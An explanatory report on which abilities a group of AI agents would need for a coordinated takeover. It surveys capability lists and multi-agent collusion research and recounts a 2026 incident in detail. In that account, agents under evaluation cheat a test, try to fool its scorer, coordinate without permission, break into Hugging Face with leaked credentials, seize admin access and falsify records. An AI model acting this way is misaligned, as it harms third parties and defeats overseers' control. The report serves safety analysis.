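# The capabilities a group of AI agents would need for a coordinated takeover

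## What an AI takeover is and which abilities researchers list for it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over decisions that humans would otherwise make, against human wishes and in a way humans cannot reverse. The idea appeared in fiction by 1920, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends in a revolt of artificial workers. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener later raised it as a serious concern. Some researchers today consider human extinction caused by AI plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

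Much of that dispute concerns abilities. To take over, an AI system with bad goals would also need abilities such as planning, getting past the people and software watching it, and obtaining machines to run on. Researchers have been listing such abilities for more than a decade, mostly for a single AI system. AI systems now often work in groups, which complicates the lists.

### Loss of control and its degrees

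Takeover is the extreme case of loss of control, a broader category in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Definitions differ on how hard regaining control must be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, defines it more loosely as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If some AI systems operated outside anyone's control on the internet for a weekend until an engineer found them and shut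 them down, the UN panel's definition would arguably apply, but the stricter one would not, because one engineer was able to regain control. People who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

Bengio and colleagues also separate active from passive loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems undermine people's measures for controlling them, for instance by disabling monitoring software. In the passive kind, people lose control without any resistance from the AI. For example, a tax office might hand more and more of its assessments to an AI system while its experienced staff retire, until ten years later no one there knows enough to overrule the system. Passive loss of control could in principle go very far, but it requires only that people find the AI useful. The lists of dangerous abilities concern the active kind, as does the term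 "takeover" as used here.

Active loss of control covers three distinct outcomes. The least severe is a foothold outside control, in which some AI systems run on machines that their developers cannot find or reach. The second is lasting large-scale disruption, which is judged by the damage it causes. As one measure, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a risk becomes "extreme" at tens of thousands of lives lost, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. The third is control of a society, in which AI systems decide what governments, armies and large firms do, and people have no way to take those decisions back.

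*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly distinguishes "bounded" loss of control from a "strict" form that is permanent and affects all nations. It also describes a less severe category, deviation, which it does not count as loss of control, although some contained instances may be early warnings. The strict form requires more than control of a society, since a society can be one country.

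Evidence for one of these outcomes is not evidence for the next, because each depends on different things. A foothold depends on computers. Disruption depends on being able to damage something that many people rely on, which a terrorist group can do without being close to governing. Control of a society depends on what very large numbers of people continue to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) accepts much of this, though it treats takeover as a very serious danger. It argues that until robots are as dexterous and as common as humans, a rogue AI would have to rely on people for anything physical, and on human industry for its energy and hardware. Someone could stop stolen servers by cutting their power. The paper suggests that an AI might overcome this dependence through persuasion, for example by offering a dictator technological or political advantages in return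 for cooperation. That may be true, but supporting it would require evidence about dictators and persuasion, which a successful break-in on a test network does not provide.

### Agents, weights, and the difference between can and does

This report is about AI agents, which are models connected to tools and memory that pursue a task over many steps with little human input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, defines agents by a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. By this definition, a chatbot that explains how to fix a faulty program is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when it can open the files, change them, run the tests, read the error messages and try something else.

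Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, which does the planning; a harness, the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back in; and a scaffold, further software that gives the model particular tools or a memory. They use words like "plan" and "collude" to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent. Bengio and colleagues likewise define dangerous capabilities only by a system's observable outputs and their effects. Researchers can therefore ask whether an agent is able to deceive people without first settling whether it has a mind.

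A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. A person or agent with a copy of the weights and suitable machines can run the model without the company that offers it, whereas someone who steals the password to an AI account loses access when the company closes the account. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models.

The most important distinction is between capability, what a system can do when it tries, and propensity, what it tends to do unprompted. An agent that breaks into a practice network because a tester told it to has shown capability. If an agent breaks into a network while tidying a spreadsheet for a user, it has shown propensity as well. Shevlane and colleagues based their testing scheme on this distinction. Their rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities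 would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that its goals turn out wrong.

Capability and propensity are harder to measure separately than to define separately. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. In such cases, a model's propensity distorts the measurement of its capability. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task or that it did not do it on that occasion, and the tester cannot tell which from the score alone.

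Capability and propensity are not enough without an opportunity to act, so Bengio and colleagues add the deployment environment as another factor. They break it down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. A customer-service chatbot and an agent that manages cloud computers might run on identical weights, but only the agent can start new machines. According to Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment "came together in a real system" in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel does not predict severe loss of control from this, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

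### Three lists of abilities

The best-known early list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, sets out six "cognitive superpowers" together with what each would be for:

- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
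- social manipulation, for getting support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and again for escape;
- technology research, for military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning money to spend on all of the above.

Bostrom counts an ability as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. He does not think an AI would have to start with all six superpowers, because it could use one to develop another. A system good enough at AI research, for example, could build itself the social skills it lacked. In his takeover scenario, researchers make a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and perhaps acquires whatever superpowers were missing. Next, it prepares in secret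 while pretending to be nice, and finally it acts in the open.

In the same chapter, Bostrom also asks what a "wise singleton" would need to spread through much of the accessible universe. A singleton is a power with perfect internal coordination and no opponents, and a wise one is patient and alert to existential risks. He thinks present human intelligence would be enough. This second threshold is lower than the first mostly because the singleton has no opponents, so the ability a takeover requires depends on who is resisting and how well.

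Critics questioned whether greater intelligence necessarily brings greater power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, pointed out that brains grew far more in size and complexity before humans appeared than in the last stage that produced us, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence beside a human to a human beside a mouse, but Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant beside a mouse. Another critique, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), notes that the six superpowers closely resemble the things Bostrom expects an AI to value as means to its ends. For example, the power "technology research" resembles the value "technological perfection". This is a reason for some caution, since a reader can easily mistake what an AI would find useful for what it would be able to do.

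Shevlane and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, had the more practical aim of working out what developers should test for. They considered harm caused by malicious users as well as harm caused by the model itself. They name nine dangerous capabilities and describe each concretely enough that one could imagine a test for it. For example, a model capable of political strategy might score highly in forecasting competitions about world affairs. Most leading developers now test for such abilities, and several tie safeguards to the results.

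The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the newest list, a table of seven capabilities that Bengio and colleagues describe as a non-exhaustive selection relevant to loss of control. The comparison below groups the entries by purpose, though only approximately, since some fit in two rows.

| Purpose | Bostrom (2014), from *Superintelligence 8* | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
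|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and carrying out plans | Strategizing | Long-horizon planning; political strategy | Agentic capabilities |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion and manipulation; deception | Persuasion; deception; theory of mind |
| Breaking into computers | Hacking | Cyber-offense | Only in the accompanying text |
| Improving or building AI | Intelligence amplification | AI development | No entry |
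| Weapons and other technology | Technology research | Weapons acquisition | No entry |
| Money and resources | Economic productivity | Part of self-proliferation | No entry |
| Making working copies | No entry | Self-proliferation | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Knowing its own situation, avoiding oversight | No entry | Situational awareness | Situational awareness; oversight evasion |

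All the lists include planning and influence over people. They also include hacking, if one counts the passage in which Bengio and colleagues discuss offensive abilities that could deter others from regaining control. The abilities added in 2023 fit the way AI has developed. A large model runs on a company's servers, and the company tests it before release. It therefore matters whether the model can tell a test from real use, which is the core of situational awareness, and whether it could get itself running elsewhere. Deception also became a separate item, although Bostrom's scenario had already relied on it in the phase where the AI pretends to be nice. "Theory of mind", added in 2026, is the ability to infer and predict what people believe and why they act.

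Unlike Bostrom's list, the 2026 table doesn't include weapons, earning money or AI research, though Bengio and colleagues mention elsewhere that automated AI research could accelerate loss of control. The lists probably differ because Bostrom's covers what an AI would need to take control of the world, while the 2026 table covers what it would need to escape human control and stay free of it. In theory, a system could have all seven of the newer abilities and secure its independence but still be unable to run a country. Citing the 2026 table as a checklist for takeover would therefore understate what a takeover requires.

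Bengio and colleagues state that experts disagree about which combination of abilities loss of control would require, and at what level, so the table does not show what would be sufficient even for that outcome. They add that the field lacks detailed threat models and that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which makes it hard to tell when a threshold has been crossed. The older lists suggest that counting abilities does not help much. If Bostrom is right that one ability can generate others, a system with one very strong skill may be closer to the goal than a system with five middling ones. Shevlane and colleagues note that a user, hired online workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks. But one missing ability can also block all the rest, so a system with six of the seven may still be far from the goal.

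In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. The systems failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress, and had resisted shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. Loss of control, they wrote, would require several abilities used together, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. That still seems right, but their assessment of the systems is dated. It was published months before the Hugging Face breach, and its chart on self-replication covers Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were already behind the frontier by then.

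### What changes when there are several agents

None of the three lists has an entry for working with other AI systems. The closest mentions are "delegate tasks", in the 2026 description of agentic capabilities, and the operation of "a large number of other AI systems", in Shevlane and colleagues' description of self-proliferation. Bostrom's singleton has no coordination problem by definition. Shevlane and colleagues do mention collusion between AI systems, but they classify it under alignment, as something a model might be induced to do, rather than as a capability. That was reasonable in 2023, but colluding well is also a skill, and agents that all wanted to cooperate might still be bad at it.

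A group of agents, which news reports often call a swarm, is several agents that can affect or communicate with one another. Two copies of a model that serve different customers are not a group unless they have a channel between them, such as a shared folder.

A group of agents can make more attempts than a single agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that training a leading model is very expensive but copying it is not, so developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. If one agent has a 1% chance of succeeding at something, a hundred agents trying independently have about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99^100). This calculation assumes independence, but copies of one model tend to share its blind spots, and extra attempts don't help if they all fail for the same reason. Hammond and colleagues list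 correlated failures among the risks of homogeneous systems.

A group of agents can also divide the work. One can search while another writes and another checks, each with its own tools and record of what it has done. *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's view that a "collective superintelligence" has an advantage on tasks that can be split into parts and run in parallel, and that it improves by gaining members or organising them better. Tasks that depend on one difficult insight benefit much less. Bostrom assigns such tasks to "quality" superintelligence, a mind that can do what others in practice cannot.

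A group of agents can also have abilities that none of its members has alone. Suppose one agent can read a company's customer records but cannot send anything outside the company, while another can send messages outside but cannot open the records. They can leak the data only by working together, so a safety check that examined each agent's permissions separately would pass them both. Hammond and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for new kinds of goals or capabilities that arise when harmless systems combine. Reid and colleagues likewise warn that populations of agents could acquire collective capabilities that no individual agent possesses and nobody in charge approved.

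*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models this idea mathematically, with agents that try to gain computing resources by hacking and use them to add more agents. When each agent works alone, whether the population can grow depends on how capable the individual agents are, and the starting number makes no difference. When they collaborate, the population grows unchecked once it exceeds a critical size, even if no single agent becomes more capable. This result comes from a deliberately minimal model, not from observing real agents, but it shows that testing one agent at a time could miss the effect of population size.

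Agents in a group can also get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents are after and what people wanted from them. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal, as when two delivery robots each wait for the other to go through a door. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, such as two purchasing agents that bid against each other until both employers overpay. Collusion is cooperation where people did not want any, and the standard example is a market in which pricing agents keep prices high together. Seven risk factors can feed these failures:

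- information asymmetries, where agents hold private information;
- network effects, where a small change in some agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, which can favour undesirable behaviour during training and use;
- destabilising dynamics, such as feedback loops between agents that adapt to one another;
- problems of commitment and trust;
- emergent agency;
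- multi-agent security, meaning new kinds of threats and vulnerabilities.

Hammond and colleagues devised the taxonomy for ordinary deployments, where engineers want to eliminate miscoordination and conflict. Both would also hinder a group of agents attempting a takeover. A coordinated takeover would need unsanctioned coordination, meaning agents working together in a way their developers or users did not permit. This amounts to collusion when it works against those people. Keeping good notes, handing over work cleanly and trusting accurate reports from other agents make an agent a better product, and would presumably also help it take part in a takeover.

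Collusion also threatens a common safety measure, in which some developers have one AI system monitor another and report what it does wrong. The measure fails if the two systems cooperate. Hammond and colleagues include this among the implications of their taxonomy for AI safety. In February 2025, they also wrote that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon be interacting. They called for multi-agent tests of dangerous capabilities, including collusion and overriding safeguards.

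## Coordination among agents without permission

AI agents that work together against their developers' wishes face much the same problems as people who conspire. Employees rigging an office competition, for example, must want compatible results, have a way to talk, know which colleagues are willing to take part, divide up the work, and trust one another not to back out or tell the boss. A group of AI agents needs a version of each.

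Agents can coordinate without having the same aim, as long as their aims are compatible. For example, an agent finishing a spreadsheet and another repairing a program may both benefit from the same password. If their aims conflict, better communication may only help them obstruct each other.

Agents can communicate through anything that one can write to and another can read. Without such a channel, copies of a model may still act alike, but an agent that finds a password cannot pass it on.

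Agents also have to recognise partners. A note in a shared folder could come from a willing agent, an agent with a conflicting task, or a human tester. An agent that cannot tell these apart may reveal the plan to somebody who will stop it, or follow an impostor's instructions. Agents need a division of labour too, because without one they may duplicate or overwrite each other's work.

Trust can fail because a member takes the benefits without sharing the burdens, or because a member reports the group to a human. Reporting is a particular problem for large groups. If each of 700 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would report is below 0.1% (0.99^700). But copies of one model are far from independent, so if one copy would never report, perhaps none would.

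### Experiments on collusion

Early research on collusion between language models focused on channels for secret communication. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) examined whether models could hide messages in innocent-looking text. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) studied what agents do when they already have a private channel.

In one test for collusion, AI agents share a task, such as allocating software repairs or transferring patients between hospitals. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and all of them are supposed to try to raise the group's joint score. They discuss the task over several rounds and then act. The researchers give some of the agents, called the coalition, a secret channel that the others cannot read.

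Let F(x) be the joint score when the agents' decisions are x. Nakamura and colleagues call a coalition S "Δ-collusive" if its decisions lower the joint score by at least Δ:

F(x*) − F(x_S, x_−S) ≥ Δ

Here x* is the decisions the agents reach when nobody colludes, x_S is the coalition's decisions, and x_−S is a fixed baseline for everyone else. Suppose four pupils divide chores and would normally score 20 points. If two of them privately agree to take the easy chores and the total drops to 15, the pair is collusive for any Δ up to 5. A pair that chose badly would also lower the total, so the formula alone cannot distinguish collusion from incompetence. Nakamura and colleagues also measure how much the coalition gains and have a language model rate the conversations for collusion.

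Some researchers model each agent as if it were maximising a mixture, (1 − λ)F + λG, where F is the joint score and G is the coalition's hidden aim. An agent with λ = 0 pursues only the joint score, and an agent with λ = 1 pursues only the hidden aim. The researchers can tell the agents to pursue G, or they can leave G out of the instructions and test whether the agents still behave as though λ were above zero. They call it "unprompted collusion" when agents do this without being told to.

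In tests of nineteen models, Nakamura and colleagues gave two ordinary agents a secret channel, and most of the models showed some tendency to collude without being prompted. Some of this behaviour looked like ordinary teamwork. In their example of an unprompted message, one agent privately told its partner that it was claiming the job of copying posters and suggested that they avoid picking the same task. The collusion was much clearer in the example from agents that had been told to collude, where one proposed nudging the others towards the heavy poster work while it pranked the teacher. The unprompted result suggests that a private channel can tilt decisions in a pair's favour, but it is far from showing that the agents were plotting.

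Agents also often planned in their messages to collude but then did not act collusively, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor would have to read the messages to detect these attempts and check the actions to avoid overestimating the damage.

Agents can sometimes collude without a private channel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a market game in which three to eight agents sold goods at the same cost to each seller, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. But a price is a single number, so agents could not share a long plan this way.

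### Copies of one model can sabotage each other

Copies of a model can fail to cooperate even though they have the same weights and similar habits. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. In every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged each other by disabling accounts and repeatedly shutting down programs.

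Anthropic ran 120 runs per model and gave the agents four hours in each. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models tested, ended with one agent forcibly locking out the others or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, a much more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one agent had locked out the others first. The agents in each run were copies of the same model but had conflicting instructions, so sharing weights did not give them a common aim.

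The truces show a skill that could help or harm people. In many successful episodes the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in, which is what a developer would want. But in several Mythos 5 episodes the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers gave up the project to the winner, abandoning their users' instructions under an agreement that no user had approved. The winning agent had also looked for a contest that appeared neutral but would probably favour its own language.

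Agents with similar habits can cause trouble even when their aims are compatible. In one test, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate branches of a project the same name. In another, agents that had to share a computer system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate, flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. The agents could talk to each other, but they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time.

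Agents also struggled to divide up interdependent work. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Agents based on the oldest models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes, then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by not working in each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files extensively and got most of their changes accepted.

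Anthropic tested trust by giving an agent four sources of information, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could identify the liar by comparing reports, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. In a separate test, groups of four agents chose between two options, with the decisive facts split among the members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in sharing facts and believing what other members shared.

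Such failures would hinder both a takeover and ordinary work, but newer models already do better on several of the tests. Anthropic also expects agents outside the lab to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger group of agents had cooperated without permission before Anthropic published these results in August 2026. In July, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchanged messages for several days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) both appeared on 26 August and describe the events in detail. The METR report is by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research,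 an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI.

About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its training had emphasised persistence and collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which is public, but OpenAI had switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure what the models could do.

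The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. The test's creators estimate that this unintended defect affects 30–40% of the target programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

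On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI had given the agents access to this store so they could install software, and they had discovered they could also leave notes there. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, there were more than 70,000 messages and files. In the essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls assuming that earlier reports of agents "leaving notes" were garbled. The investigators found several active communication platforms, including a message board older than the main one.

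Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and received perfect scores. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, although OpenAI was not running that check. Their belief was reasonable, because ExploitGym's published code does penalise answers obtained this way, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

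The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents thought the company's systems might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that could reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents gained access to the company's servers, and hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part. OpenAI reports that its agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

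The two accounts differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they mainly wanted information about the scorer, because many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Both motives concern passing the test, but 66 of the agents also showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

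### How the agents organised themselves

After about ten hours, the agent that started the board handed over its work, sending a file of findings to another agent that had arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. This successor became an important coordinator, sending roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed on parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the successor.

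The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. An agent could declare itself the owner of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. One team had agreed that only one member could replace a certain file. The file disappeared while that member was silent, so a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later thanked the teammate. The system worked less well when another agent proposed something riskier and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Elsewhere, agents ignored requests to hold off and overwrote each other's work.

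Agents could easily recognise partners at first, because almost everyone on the board was a copy of the same model with a similar task. But anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers check that messages under one name came from the same agent. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

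The agents' willingness to make sacrifices is harder to explain. Some experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing, while the benefit went to other agents. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, often among agents with little computing budget left. They also targeted agents that had already seen a calculated flag, because these agents believed they were disqualified and so had less to lose. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay it by two hours. A recruiter told it that the result would "save hundreds", and it apparently decided to go ahead.

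The agents were not always this generous. The agent that first proposed one such experiment prepared its own version, but deleted it minutes before submitting because the risk to its own task seemed too high. Still, METR did not notice agents free-riding on others' work, and agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report the group or stop it. If each of the 700 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting, at least one would almost certainly have done so. Either the chance was much lower, or the agents' choices were strongly correlated. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity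 as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request private data, another agent vetoed this on ethical grounds.

METR thinks that by cooperating, the agents achieved some things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a long time to work. However, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, and METR could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. For example, the agents spent considerable effort predicting when their machines would restart and repeatedly got it wrong. In one early test, an agent followed another's suggestion for forcing a restart and never came back.

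### How OpenAI discovered the attack

OpenAI had several earlier opportunities to notice the behaviour. Agents in training runs had been leaving each other notes since 12 May, when one wrote a request for a missing file. By 26 May, an internal team had observed an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents using the package store to communicate, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the run.

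The volume of agent activity then made the store unavailable on 4 July. Investigators found that agents had obtained administrator access to the store, so OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and fixed the weaknesses that had been found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise at the time how significant the communication between agents was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were using a new board the next day.

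The attack faded before OpenAI noticed it. Early on 12 July, many agents, including several of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks an external process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an intruder had breached its systems. OpenAI still did not know about its role. On 19 July, an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems prompted another investigation. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. OpenAI publicly disclosed the connection on 21 July.

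METR's account of the agents' behaviour has some important gaps. It mainly covers 7–13 July, although the message boards began earlier and the attacks on OpenAI's systems continued later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could not run experiments on the main model. Some LessWrong commenters argued that an investigation on these terms was not independent. METR accepted about $400,000 in free computing credit but no payment, and it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied much more data when earlier sets proved incomplete.

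METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and warns that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated those agents were. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the accounts of teamwork. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts, though every case it found was a small and obvious test. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the joint findings, adds that the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

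### What the incident implies about takeover

Agents can cooperate in dangerous ways even if none of them wants power. Suppose that every agent in a group cares only about the score on its current task. More machines, passwords and control over the scoring may help all of them, so they have a reason to work together to get these things, even if their tasks differ. If the agents were capable enough, the surest way to secure high scores might be to control the scoring systems and prevent people from interfering. The result could be close to a takeover, even though no agent started with that aim.

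The July incident fits the beginning of this argument. The agents sought control over their own evaluation and built up access that was useful for many purposes. That access also outlasted the agents that first obtained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the package store.

The later steps are more doubtful. A takeover would have to last, but an agent that cares only about its current score has little reason to preserve a group after its own run ends. The founder's handover to a better-funded successor shows that a project can continue after one member leaves, but both agents had the same task and were trying to pass the same test.

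A more reassuring reading is that poor security and badly designed training caused the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company had also assigned impossible hacking tasks to thousands of agents that rarely gave up and could communicate through a shared store. Some LessWrong commenters thought the test was so hazardous that developers should retire it.

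Training probably contributed too. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was unavailable, and that training then reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents should not have, rose sharply. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tests with the instructions and software that its customers use, and found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

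If this reading is right, developers can prevent much of the problem by isolating agents properly, removing impossible tasks, and taking alarms seriously. The incident would still be relevant to takeover, because lax security explains why the agents had a channel but not why over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined an attack that many of them recognised as outside their task. Training explains that better, and companies will keep training agents to collaborate because collaboration is useful. The important question is whether companies can teach agents to collaborate only with permission. The hundredfold reduction is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI's own early experiments on one kind of task.

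Checking agents one at a time may also become less effective. Another LessWrong commenter worried that staff might not be able to tell from a single transcript that agents were coordinating, particularly if they had to handle alerts from hundreds of agents and relied on summaries written by similar models. In July, the agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, so better monitoring could have caught it.

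The incident is weaker evidence of how a group would respond to determined opposition, since nobody was trying to stop the attack for most of its duration. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, one of the remaining agents guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another told the board that its credential no longer worked. By then, other agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's package store, where they obtained administrator credentials the same day.

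## Long plans and keeping unauthorised agents running

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked on their project for about five days. Takeover scenarios usually assume plans that last weeks or months, because many of the steps, such as earning money or winning someone's trust, are slow. A government would take much longer to become dependent on an AI system. In Bostrom's scenario, the AI goes through a phase of secret preparation before it acts openly.

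A plan that long requires memory, and today's language models mostly do not learn as they work. Their weights stay the same, and their only record of earlier steps is the text in their context window, which has a limited length. An agent that works for a month therefore depends on its notes, as does any copy that takes over from it. The July agents managed this fairly well with message boards and handover files, but only for days.

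Errors also become harder to fix, because later steps build on earlier ones. A couple who discover in the week before their wedding that they booked the hall for the wrong date also have to deal with the caterer, the band and a hundred guests. An agent would have to notice such a mistake, work out what else depends on it, and fix everything without causing new problems.

Long plans also require judgement about whether to go ahead, wait or give up when important facts are missing. The July agent mistook Hugging Face's lockout for an overloaded service. A person with a month's work at stake would probably have been more suspicious.

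### The time horizon measure

The best-known measure of this kind of ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it partly because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for each step.

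METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, of which there are over a hundred, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If t is the human working time and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

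P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

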